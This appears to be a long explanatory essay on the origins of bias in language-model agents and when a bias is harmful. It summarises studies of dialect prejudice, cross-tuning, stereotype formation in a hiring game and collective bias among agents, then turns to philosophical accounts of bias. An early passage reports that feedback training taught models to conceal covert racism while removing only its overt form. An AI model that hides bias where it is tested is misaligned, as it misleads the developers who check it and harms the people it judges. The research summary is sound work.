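|---|---|---|
| Overt, about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert, about speakers of the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

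The gap between overt and covert stereotypes more than doubled, from 0.93 to 2.08, because the overt stereotypes improved. The small change in the covert ones could easily be chance. Hofmann and colleagues describe this as teaching models to conceal their racism. One could also say, more plainly, that the feedback changed only the behaviour people were looking at. Developers filter and train against open racism because they know about it, as the researchers point out, but nobody was doing the same for prejudice about dialect.

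Either way, a developer who checked only direct questions would conclude that the bias was gone. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar results by Zhao and colleagues, who found that overt and covert biases often differed and that training against overt bias did not necessarily affect covert bias.

Hu and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Output from models with preference training tended to favour "us" less and show less hostility to "them" than output from the models they were built from, even though the test contained no requests for opinions about any group. The comparison is flawed because the preference-trained models needed a longer prompt. In the few models that could handle both prompts, the longer one sometimes raised the scores and sometimes lowered them. Still, the results are evidence that preference training can reduce some biases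 that direct questions would miss.

A better test would measure both kinds of bias in a single model at each stage of its training. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers to give outside researchers the access they would need for this. Lin and Li noted in *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) that there is little work on reducing covert bias.

### From a single choice to an agent's work

In the tests of dialect and hiring, a model made one hypothetical decision with almost no relevant information. An agent that screens job applicants would read whole applications, and good evidence about the candidates might reduce the effect of prejudice. The agent would also decide what to look up. If it shares the tendency to test only what fits its current guess, an early suspicion about a candidate could lead it to search for faults and find some. The tests examined neither possibility, so we can't assume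 their results apply to agents at work.

The question is already practical. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a paper on clinical decisions, describes the growing use of language models in health care, including triage (sorting patients by urgency). Marin-Llobet and colleagues point to their use in screening job applicants and making loan decisions.

Having a person approve each decision may not be enough to protect against a model's bias. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which people worked with a biased model. When the bias was moderate, participants adopted the model's racial preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted only when the bias was extreme and obvious, so a moderate bias could affect more decisions than a blatant one.

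## Are harmful biases copied from text or formed by the agent itself?

Filtering an agent's training text can prevent only the biases that come from the text. Hu and colleagues removed sentences from the tweets a small model trained on, which stopped it from becoming more partisan, and similar filtering might weaken the hospital agent's belief that nurses are women. But suppose the ward starts using porters from four villages that nobody has ever written about. The agent asks a porter from one village to move a bed. The move goes well, so the agent asks someone from the same village next time. After a month, it rates that village highly and doubts the other three, though it has hardly tried them. It formed this belief from its own experience, so filtering its training text would not have prevented it.

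### Swapping the fine-tuning data

If a bias does come from training, it could come from pretraining or from the sample responses used in fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two with a method they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two collections of instructions with responses. Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format, while Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant. If biases come mainly from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same collection should have similar biases. If they come mainly from pretraining, models built on the same pretrained model should have similar biases.

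Fine-tuning also involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples. The researchers therefore trained each of the four combinations with three different random seeds, for 12 models in total. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than knowledge test scores did, so a single training run is weak evidence of where a bias came from.

They tested every model for 32 cognitive biases with pairs of prompts, much as Kraishan did. For anchoring, one prompt asked how much to allocate to some purpose, and the other first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. Each model ended up with a list of 32 scores, and the distance between two lists shows how much two models differ in their biases. The silhouette score measures how well the models fit a proposed grouping:

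s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a model's average distance from the other models in its own group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

Grouping the models by pretraining gave an average of 0.104, while grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, not much better than the 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining clearly mattered more, but even the groups based on it were loose, with an average distance of 1.18 between models with the same pretraining and 1.33 between models with different pretraining. The instruction data also had a small but statistically significant effect in a more detailed comparison based on scores for individual scenarios.

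Fine-tuning strongly affected how much bias the models showed. On one measure of belief bias, a form of the content effect described earlier, T5 scored −0.03 and OLMo 0.04 before fine-tuning. After their original fine-tuning, they scored 0.50 and −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the T5 models still had positive scores and most of the OLMo models negative ones. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a latent bias, which fine-tuning then brings out. The near-zero scores before fine-tuning could also occur because a model without fine-tuning may not follow the questions well enough to show a consistent preference.

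The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. Even so, they tested only four base models, all small by current standards. To save money in the main experiment, they adjusted relatively few parameters during fine-tuning and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have reduced Flan's influence.

T5 and OLMo also differ in more than their pretraining text. Their size, their architecture and how their developers prepared the data are different, and any of these could make their biases differ. Isolating the effect of the text would require pretraining the same model on different texts, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive. The word embeddings described earlier are better evidence of the text's effect because they are calculated from text alone. Hu and colleagues' work with tweets is also better evidence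 because they kept the model the same and changed only the text.

### Copying what people reportedly do

An agent can also acquire a bias after training, from text it reads while working. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, the prompt reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. These choices show only that people prefer the larger amount, but GPT-4o inferred every time that people liked Tenits better. Both models then tended to favour Tenits in their own choices, about as strongly as when the prompt reported a real preference, such as for 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas.

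The researchers also tested loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They offered the models coin tosses with a possible win of $6 and various possible losses. A player who accepts a loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 gives losses somewhere between 6/5 and 6/4 times the weight of gains, so the researchers recorded the midpoint:

λ = (6/5 + 6/4) / 2 = 1.35

λ measures loss aversion, and a value of 1 means none. GPT-4o averaged 1.09 with nothing to read. It averaged 1.79 after reading the abstract of a paper that estimated people's λ at 1.96, and 1.04 after reading one that estimated it at 1.07. Qwen shifted in the same direction but much less, averaging 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

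Yechiam and Tarabeih call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because papers that document a human error make the models commit it. But the prompt had told the models to use only the information provided, so they may have answered like the people in the paper because they were following instructions. In another of their experiments, which did not include this instruction, GPT-4o's loss aversion (λ) was 1.26 after a report that most people in a study of 10,583 were loss averse, and 1.07 after a report that most were the opposite. This effect was smaller, and it was nearly as large when the report described a study of only 43 people.

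These experiments show that filtering the training text is not enough for an agent that reads other people's documents. Because the reports were in the prompt, the experiments do not show that papers about bias have the same effect when they are part of the training text. Calling the behaviour a bias did not reliably prevent imitation. Having GPT-4o judge all the coin tosses together instead of one by one did help. It then copied people only when the win and the loss were equal, where doing so cost nothing on average.

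### Four groups with equal ability

In all of these cases, the bias was already somewhere in the text. Wu and colleagues used a game from psychology to test whether models can form a bias that isn't in the text. The player is a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City and fills 40 vacancies, one per round. Each vacancy has four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks one, learns immediately whether the hire succeeded, and tries to make as many successful hires as possible. The 20 jobs are of four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The player does not know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

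The researchers measured how far a player steered groups into particular types of job. If p is the share of a group's hires that went to each type, the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

is 0 bits when all the hires were for one type and 2 bits when they were spread evenly over all four. The stratification index is the gap between an even spread and what the player did:

stratification index = 2 − average H of the four groups

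Suppose a player hires only Tufa as doctors and only Aima as lawyers, and divides the other two types of job equally between the Reku and the Weki. The Tufa and Aima each have an entropy of 0 bits, and the Reku and Weki each have 1 bit. The average is 0.5, so the index is 1.5.

| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 |
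| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs, and ten random jobs are rarely spread evenly. People stratified the groups much more than random assignment would, and the leading models stratified them more than people did.

If models had inherited their stereotypes, they would give the same groups the same jobs in every game. So Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's jobs changed between games, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. If each group got one type of job at random in every game, the average would be 0.75, because two games would match a quarter of the time. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so most of the stereotypes were new in each game.

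The researchers also replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs that people stereotypically associate with them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still stratified the groups heavily, with indexes between 1.21 and 1.52, but the changes between games fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, so the models mostly applied associations they already had about the real groups.

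The invented names may not have been completely neutral. As a check, the researchers had each model fill a single vacancy with no history 400 times per prompt, and calculated the index for all 400 choices together. The results ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. With 400 choices spread evenly over the groups, chance would produce an index of only about 0.02. Wu and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the models had no prior associations, but they compare them with 0.25, which is the score for random assignment with 40 choices. The highest result came from Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered directly, and its stereotypes also changed least between games (0.30). Some of its stratification may therefore have been inherited.

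### How sensible choices produce a stereotype

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, had already worked out how this can happen without any prejudice to begin with. They simulated an agent that asks for help from one of four groups in each of 40 rounds. It estimates each group's helpfulness as

expected success rate = (1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

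The agent's estimate starts at 1/2 for every group. If the agent asks a Tufa and gets help, its estimate for the Tufa rises to 2/3, then to 3/4 after a second success. The estimates for the other groups stay at 1/2 because the agent has learned nothing about them.

The agent chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems. For each group, it randomly draws a success rate from those its evidence makes plausible, then picks the group with the highest draw. It still tries the other groups occasionally, but less often as the Tufa keep helping. All four groups help 90% of the time. The agent's estimate is close to this rate for its favourite group and too low for the others.

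When the four groups had different success rates (10%, 30%, 50% and 90%), the same method found the best group and estimated most of the others fairly accurately. An agent that chose at random among equal groups also made more accurate estimates. The stereotype therefore depends on both the agent's strategy and an environment where the first choice is usually good enough.

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths then tested people, including 2,005 in their larger experiment. After 40 rounds, participants estimated how many times out of 100 a member of each group would help, and the correct answer was always 90.

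| How participants met the groups | Highest estimate | Second | Third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 90 | 84 | 77 | 68 |
| By choosing for themselves | 84 | 72 | 62 | 52 |
| By seeing another participant's choices and results | 89 | 75 | 65 | 54 |

Even people who met the groups at random perceived some differences between them, but people who chose whom to meet perceived larger ones. People who only saw someone else's choices and results perceived differences just as large, so the cause was the lopsided sample, not the feeling of being in control.

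When the groups are equal, every pattern of hiring earns the same reward on average, so reward alone gives the agent no reason to stop stereotyping. The stereotyping harms the Weki who are never considered for a job as a doctor.

The same process can explain the models' behaviour in the hiring game if it happens separately for each type of job. It also fits the earlier finding that language models tend to settle too early in bandit games. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation further by lowering every applicant's chance of success to 10%, so most first choices failed. The models then tried more groups and stratified them less, as the explanation predicts, though only two combinations of model and prompt scored below random assignment.

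In another version, each group was best at one type of job, with success rates ranging from 75% to 90%. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. This is weaker evidence of poor exploration than it seems, because with four groups and four types of job, 40 rounds allow only two or three trials of each combination, and even a careful player could hardly tell 90% from 75%. However, the models did no better with 80 rounds.

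Stratification was significantly stronger in newer and larger models. When the models answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. This is better evidence than the earlier comparisons of model size that a bias can get worse as models advance, though the newest models tested date from 2025. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw firmer conclusions from past results, so an early success influences their later choices more.

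### Paying for variety

Most of the obvious remedies did little. Having the models reason before each choice usually reduced stratification only slightly. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made a significant difference to only one of the four models tested, and that model still scored 0.91. Asking the models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

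Information about individuals helped more. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo reduced it by 0.42. The models seem to have partly distinguished relevant characteristics from irrelevant ones, an ability they probably did not learn during the game.

The remedy that worked best was an explicit reward for variety. For each hire, the player received an extra

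bonus = 1 / (1 + n)

where n is the number of people from the same group it had already hired for that type of job. This resembles the novelty bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, but counts hires instead of visits. Suppose a model has hired three Tufa as doctors and no Weki, and expects success rates of 90% and 50%. Another Tufa is worth 0.9 + 1/4 = 1.15 points, and a Weki is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so it now pays to hire the Weki. With this bonus, almost all the models scored below random assignment, and also below people who were offered the same bonus. Gemini was the exception.

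The bonus rewards variety whether or not the model learns anything from it. A low index therefore shows that the models followed the incentive, but not that their impressions of the groups became more accurate. When Wu and colleagues secretly made each group suited to a different type of job, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires. A designer would need to know beforehand whether the groups differed, which is usually what the agent is supposed to find out.

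### Biases that only show up in company

Agents can also develop a bias by interacting with each other. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two agents each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five rounds and did not know it was part of a larger group. Yet the whole group ended up using the same letter.

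Some letters won much more often than others, although each should have won equally often if the agents had no preference. The researchers looked for the cause in a game with only two letters, Q and M. With nothing in memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split in 10,000 trials. It chose M 48.7% of the time in the second round, again showing no clear preference, and 56.3% in the third. An agent almost always kept a letter that had just matched and changed one that had not, so this small advantage grew until everyone used M. Even groups that started out agreeing on Q drifted to M without outside pressure.

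Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias among individually unbiased agents, but their data suggest that the individual agents already had a preference. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45% of the time. An unbiased agent would treat the two cases alike. The preference showed only after certain experiences, so a test with an empty memory could not detect it.

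*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that the experiment cannot rule out that the models simply reproduce their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that agents have to adapt to their partners in order to agree, whereas a model reciting a memorised answer would choose a predetermined letter whatever its partners did. This is a good argument against memorisation of the outcome. But the lopsided reactions to Q and M could still come from pretraining, especially since Ashery and colleagues also found collective bias in models without fine-tuning.

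Later work shows that a group's bias can differ greatly from its members' biases. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) compared individual and group preferences for eleven pairs of words in four models. Interaction sometimes amplified an existing preference, sometimes overrode one and sometimes created a new one. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents. As groups got larger, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew, while each agent's own bias tended to matter less. Testing a single agent may therefore reveal little about a large group. But Ashery and colleagues used only letters and leave conventions about race or gender to future work.

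### Inherited, formed or both

The table sorts the main biases by their most likely origin.

| Bias | Likely origin | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice about real social groups | Inherited | Word embeddings acquire it from text alone, and models repeat it from game to game |
| Favouring "us" over "them" | Inherited, at least in part | Training on partisan tweets strengthens it |
| Cognitive biases such as anchoring | Mostly inherited from pretraining, though perhaps not all from its text | Swapping the instruction data changes the overall pattern only a little |
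| Loss aversion after reading about loss-averse people | Mixed | The text supplies the behaviour, but the model adopts it while working |
| Stereotypes about invented groups | Formed | They change from game to game |
| A group's preference for one letter | Mixed | Interaction amplifies a preference that individual agents show only after certain experiences |
| Expecting a single cause | Unknown | The experiments did not vary the training data |

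Even the stereotypes about invented groups may owe something to text. The belief that Tufa make good doctors is new, but models may have learned from text to repeat whatever worked first, since Schmied and colleagues suspect that pretraining teaches them to continue patterns. The instructions for the hiring game also mentioned that jobs may require different kinds of skills, which encourages a player to look for differences between the groups. As Wu and colleagues point out, the ability to generalise from a few examples also lets language models learn new tasks quickly, so an engineer could not simply remove it.

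## What makes a bias useful in one case and harmful in another?

Knowing where a bias came from does not settle whether an agent would be better off without it. Antony (2022) argues in *The Importance of Being Partial* that people's good and bad biases can grow out of the same mental dispositions.

Antony starts from what she calls the bias paradox. From the 1980s, feminist scholars argued that men's dominance had distorted work in history, biology and other fields. Many of them also rejected the ideal of impartial knowledge, because everyone knows the world from a particular position. But if nobody can be impartial, it is hard to say what was wrong with the men's partiality.

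Antony argues that knowledge has never been free of bias and cannot be. Like a learner continuing the sequence 2, 4, 8, people must choose among many explanations that fit the same evidence. They do this with biases such as preferring simple explanations and expecting the future to resemble the past. Antony thinks a bias becomes harmful when it operates in the wrong environment.

One of her examples is essentialism, the assumption that members of a kind share a hidden nature. Adults agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction of ticks do, and being wary of all ticks does little harm. The same assumption can lead people to blame a whole religion for the violence of a few of its members, while they readily see individual differences within their own group.

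Three criteria help determine whether a bias is useful or harmful: fit, yielding to evidence, and permission. A bias fits if it matches the regularities in the agent's environment, and it yields to evidence if the agent drops it when the evidence goes against it. Permission means that the bias is a fair basis for the decision at hand. A bias can be accurate and open to correction but still be an unfair basis for a decision.

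### How a biased learner can predict better

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain fit with a standard formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

A learner trained on different samples from the same environment makes slightly different predictions each time. In this formula, bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth, variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average, and noise is random variation that no learner can predict. A strong inductive bias narrows the range of answers a learner can give. This reduces variance, but it increases the formula's bias if the truth lies outside that range.

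Suppose a ward needs 100 boxes of gloves a month on average. One agent always predicts 104. Its bias is 4 and its variance is 0, so it adds 4² = 16 to the expected squared error caused by noise. A second agent averages a few months' records. Its predictions are right on average but typically miss by about 6, so its variance is 36. The biased agent is more accurate. With four times as many records, the second agent's variance would fall to 9, and it would be more accurate than the first.

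Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with weather data. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. The curves were polynomials, formulas built from powers of the date, and a polynomial's degree is its highest power. Curves of higher degree followed the sample more closely, but curves of degree 4 best predicted the temperature on other days. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve had degree 3, so that they could measure bias and variance separately. A curve of degree 2 is biased because it cannot match the true curve. It still predicted better than a curve of degree 10, which can match the true curve, because the degree-10 curve also followed the noise in each sample.

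### The dispute over heuristics

These results are part of a long argument about human judgement. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that heuristics are often useful. But Gigerenzer and Brighton complain that the pair and their collaborators designed virtually every experiment to catch people breaking a rule, which made heuristics look like a poor substitute for full calculation.

Their main counterexample is a heuristic called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, it goes through a list of clues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. It takes the clues in order of validity:

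validity = correct inferences from the clue / possible inferences from the clue

As soon as one city has the feature and the other lacks it, take-the-best chooses the first city and ignores all the remaining clues.

Across 20 data sets, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues per decision. Multiple regression, a standard method that calculates a weight for each clue, used 7.7. Regression fitted the known cases best, but take-the-best and counting the clues in favour of each option were both more accurate than regression on new cases.

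Other researchers found that neural networks and other complex methods outperformed take-the-best on the city problem when they had plenty of training examples. Brighton reanalysed the comparison, testing each method only on cities it had not trained on, and take-the-best predicted best at every sample size. The neural network had only three layers, however, so the result is weak evidence about large modern models. In one artificial environment, take-the-best had no statistical bias, but a version that also considered how the clues depended on each other predicted better.

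Much of the dispute is about which standard to apply. Kahneman and Tversky ask whether a judgement obeys logic and probability theory. Gigerenzer and Brighton ask how often the rule behind it gives the right answer where people use it. The hospital agent's glove estimate fails both standards. But staying close to a number someone has just mentioned could be a good rule on a ward where that number is usually last month's order.

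Simple rules have their greatest advantage when data are scarce. A language-model agent has trained on far more text than anyone could read, but on its first day on a new hospital ward it has almost no data about that ward, so it faces the same problem as a person starting there.

### One prior in two environments

A simple calculation shows how much fit can matter. Suppose an agent examines machines like those in the Blicket experiments, each of which follows either the "any" rule or the "all" rule. It can test each machine once, and the result indicates the true rule five times in six.

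The agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 on "any". A result that points to "all" is five times as likely if the rule really is "all", so by Bayes' rule the odds on "any" become

9/1 × 1/5 = 9/5

Even when the test points away from "any", "any" is still the better guess for this agent. A result that points to "any" strengthens that guess, so the agent answers "any" whatever the test shows. A second agent starts with even odds and always follows the test result.

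The first agent is right 90% of the time where nine machines in ten follow "any", and the second is right five times in six. The first agent's score drops to 50% where only half of the machines follow "any", while the second agent's stays the same. The first agent's prior therefore helps where more than five machines in six follow "any" and hurts where fewer do. The agent reasons correctly from the same assumption in both places, so inspecting its reasoning would not reveal whether the assumption was a good one.

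### Whether the bias yields to evidence

A third agent might be completely certain of "any". After one test per machine, nobody could tell it from the agent with 9-to-1 odds, because both always answer "any". If a second, independent test is added and both results point to "all", the 9-to-1 agent's odds on "any" fall to 9/25 and it changes its answer, but the certain agent still answers "any".

| Agent | Tests per machine | Score where nine in ten follow "any" | Score where half follow "any" |
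|---|---|---|---|
| 9-to-1 odds on "any" | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 9-to-1 odds on "any" | 2 | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| Even odds | 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Even odds | 2 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Certain of "any" | 1 or 2 | 90% | 50% |

The second test does not improve the unbiased agent's score, because with even odds that agent has to guess whenever the two results disagree. The agent with 9-to-1 odds uses its prior to break the tie. With two tests, it does as well as the unbiased agent in one environment and clearly better in the other. Enough tests will overcome any prior short of certainty.

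In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner describes how two young men in a coffee shop asked her how her homework was going when she was writing a book chapter. She does not think they wronged her by guessing, since most people who look fairly young and sit in a café with books and papers probably are doing homework. But they kept doubting her after she explained, and she considers that poor treatment.

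To pass this test, an agent must look for evidence that could prove it wrong, as well as update on the evidence it receives. The agent that kept asking porters from one village updated correctly after every job, but learned almost nothing about the other villages.

Antony thinks some biases are especially hard to correct. A preference for simple hypotheses is eventually justified by the successful predictions it leads to. A bias towards conclusions that someone wants to be true has no such check, so she thinks tobacco companies should not pay for research on smoking. She proposes including inquirers with different interests, so that no single interest controls the result.

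### When an accurate belief is the wrong basis for a decision

The scores in the table also don't show which machines the agent gets wrong. With 9-to-1 odds and two tests, it correctly identifies 97.2% of the "any" machines but only 69.4% of the "all" machines. This imbalance doesn't harm the machines, but people mind when most of the errors fall on them because they belong to a minority.

Gendler (2011) argues in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* that this leads to a dilemma. She begins with a case where ignoring group statistics is a mistake. During the Vietnam War, a fighter attacks an American plane at twilight in an area where 85% of fighters are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. The American pilot, who identifies fighters correctly 80% of the time, reports that it was Cambodian. Out of 100 fighters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones but would also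 mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. The probability that the attacker was Cambodian is therefore 12/29, or about 41%. Most people give a much higher figure because they neglect the base rate, the share of each type in the area.

Her second case is a real event from 1995. The historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few black members, while nearly all of its attendants were black. The woman did something wrong, even though her assumption that he was an attendant was consistent with the base rate.

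Gendler also describes insurance experiments by Tetlock and colleagues. Most participants thought it acceptable to use statistics on each neighbourhood's risk to set premiums, until they learned that the risk was correlated with race. Gendler concludes that people in a racially unequal society seem unable to be both fully rational and fair.

Basu rejects this conclusion in *Radical Moral Encroachment*. In her version of the case, the club has 50 staff, all black, and about 500 guests, five of them black. A black man at the club therefore has a 50/55, or 91%, chance of being a member of staff. Most people would readily believe that it will rain tomorrow on a 90% forecast, yet they object to believing that the man is a member of staff.

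Basu's explanation is that a belief is justified only if

P(belief | evidence) ≥ t

and that the threshold t depends on what is at stake. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts, that is enough for someone who merely dislikes them, but not for someone with a deadly allergy. Philosophers call the view that moral stakes can raise the threshold moral encroachment. In Basu's version, the stakes include the risk of wronging a person as well as the risk of being wrong. Beliefs about rain cannot wrong the rain.

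Gardiner defends the opposing view, evidentialism, which holds that only evidence can justify a belief. She argues that moral encroachment has odd consequences. A person picked at random probably has brown eyes, and a random prisoner is even more likely to, because of racism in the justice system. But imprisonment is a morally charged subject, so moral encroachment could forbid the belief about the prisoner while allowing the belief about the random person, which has less evidence behind it.

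She also thinks that most of the troubling beliefs are bad by ordinary standards of evidence. All the attendants at the Cosmos Club wore uniforms, but Franklin did not, and he was 80 years old. The woman gave race too much weight and ignored these better clues. This convincingly explains what happened to Franklin, but it does not cover Basu's version, where both the staff and the male guests wear tuxedos.

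Gardiner's other reply is that statistics usually justify only the belief that the man is *probably* staff. Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, doubt that this makes the belief much less offensive. They imagine someone who has stopped drinking and comes home smelling of wine because a colleague spilled some on them. The person's partner becomes more confident that they are drinking again, going from 0.1 to 0.8. The partner has not quite formed a belief, but many people would still be hurt. A higher threshold for belief cannot explain the hurt, because the partner never claims to have reached that threshold.

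Enoch and Spectre conclude that beliefs themselves do not wrong anyone. They locate the wrong in something related to the belief, such as an action or a failure to ask for an explanation. Basu disagrees in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*. She describes a waiter who cites studies to justify expecting a black diner to tip badly, and she thinks he wrongs the diner by believing this, even if he serves everyone equally well.

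It is even less clear whether a program's probabilities could wrong anybody. But a designer doesn't have to settle that question, because Enoch and Spectre also allow for duties about how to act and how much evidence to gather. An agent looking for an attendant can check for a uniform or ask, whatever probability it assigns to a person being one.

Whether a statistic is useful or harmful can also depend on what an agent uses it to explain. Antony considers the claim that most women value family over career, which she thinks is probably true. When used to explain why elite universities have so few women scientists, the claim suggests that women are like this by nature, and it hides the social conditions that make women, but not men, choose between the two. Gardiner points out that people sometimes need such facts, like the high proportion of black Americans in prison, to describe an injustice.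 Deleting these statistics from an agent's knowledge would prevent the good uses along with the bad ones.

*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* suggests, in reply to Gendler, that people can store such information without activating it if they arrange their surroundings so that nothing calls it to mind. A designer could similarly hide applicants' sex or race from an agent. This may not be enough, since the models that judged defendants by their dialect did so without being told anyone's race.

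### Bias as a departure from a norm

In *Bias*, Kelly describes a bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A coin that usually lands heads departs from the standard of a fair coin, but nobody blames it. A judge who convicts members of one ethnic group more readily on the same evidence departs from a norm of impartiality and deserves blame.

On this account, the same choice can be biased under one norm and unbiased under another. An agent that favours women when it looks for a nurse may satisfy a norm of accurate prediction but violate a norm of treating like cases alike. The account does not cover who should choose the norm.

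The reviewer of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Kelly's definition is too broad. A basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and makes the same wrong call against both teams departs from the rules systematically, but favours nobody. Kelly worries about similar examples, such as systematic mistakes in long division. He replies that he is sharpening a useful concept and does not need to match ordinary usage exactly. Psychologists already call many systematic errors of reasoning biases, so Kelly's definition fits cognitive biases better than the referee's mistake.

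In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) objects to giving "bias" a separate sense that implies no criticism. Kelly also disagrees with the idea, central to Antony's view, that biases mainly fill the gap between evidence and conclusions. He argues in *In Defense of Bias* that many typical cases of bias do not work this way. For example, a referee who clearly sees the home team commit a foul and ignores it has all the evidence he needs.

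Kelly also imagines someone born with a true belief that pit bulls are dangerous, because evolution favoured people who believed this. Kelly thinks this person can know it without any evidence, since it is no accident that the belief is right. The reviewer compares the person to a man who has a reliable inner compass but has never tested it, and says that such a man is only guessing. If an agent's bias fits one environment by luck, that gives no reason to expect it to fit the next.

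### Objects, causes and nurses

By the three criteria, a structural prior can be harmful, and a cognitive bias or an expectation about a group can be useful. Each of the hospital agent's assumptions below helps with one task and fails in others.

| Assumption | Where it helps | Where it does not fit | Where the agent fails to yield | Where the agent should not rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects persist (structural prior) | Looking for a key in the drawer where a porter left it | Keeping track of two puddles that have run together | Searching the drawer again after a nurse says she moved the key | Giving a patient medicine from a bottle it put down earlier, without rereading the label |
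| One cause is enough (cognitive bias) | Trying keys one at a time on an ordinary door | Opening a cupboard that needs both a badge and a key | Ruling out the badge even after seeing a nurse use both | Blaming one nurse for an accident before anyone has checked for other causes |
| Nurses are women (expectation about a group) | Estimating how many uniforms of each cut to order for future staff | Looking for a nurse on a ward where half of them are men | Walking past a man whose badge says "nurse" | Preferring women when shortlisting applicants for a nursing job |

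The medicine bottle shows that an assumption can be impermissible even when it involves no prejudice. The bottle is almost certainly the one the agent put down, but a mistake could kill the patient and reading the label takes a second. In Basu's terms, the threshold is high because of what is at stake, as it is for the diner with a nut allergy.

The assumption that one cause is enough counts as a cognitive bias only when it departs from a standard of good reasoning. On a ward full of ordinary doors that each open with one key, it may be the best prior. Removing it everywhere would make the agent waste time trying combinations of keys. Similarly, the agent with even odds scored lower where nearly all the machines followed the "any" rule.

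An expectation about a group is a social prejudice only if it is unjustified, so estimating uniform sizes from past staff is not prejudice. But favouring women when shortlisting job applicants would be unjustified, even if the agent has accurate figures showing that women stay in the job slightly longer on average. A man who would have stayed for 20 years would lose his chance because of what other men did, when the agent could have judged him by his own record.

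Treating individuals differently because of their group is sometimes acceptable. Before an X-ray, an AI agent should ask women of childbearing age whether they could be pregnant, although most will say no. The group statistic is a good reason to ask, and the patient's answer then helps determine what happens next.

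## Can a model tell acceptable from unacceptable patterns by predicting text alone?

Whether an agent may act on a fact such as the share of women among nurses depends on norms as well as frequencies. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025), the linguist Philip Resnik argues that text prediction gives a model no way to tell acceptable patterns from unacceptable ones. The argument has four premises:

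1. Training adjusts a language model to match the distribution of human text.
2. A model that matches it well will capture important parts of the hidden structure behind the text, meaning whatever goes on in people's heads when they write.
3. That structure includes grammar and naive physics (an everyday sense of how objects behave), but also stereotypes, extreme nationalism and misinformation.
4. Nothing in the training objective marks the harmful parts.

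Resnik concludes that harmful biases follow inevitably from the design of these models, and are not a bug that developers could fix.

A small calculation illustrates the last premise. Training reduces a quantity called cross-entropy, which for a single word is on average

loss = −Σ p(word) · log₂ q(word)

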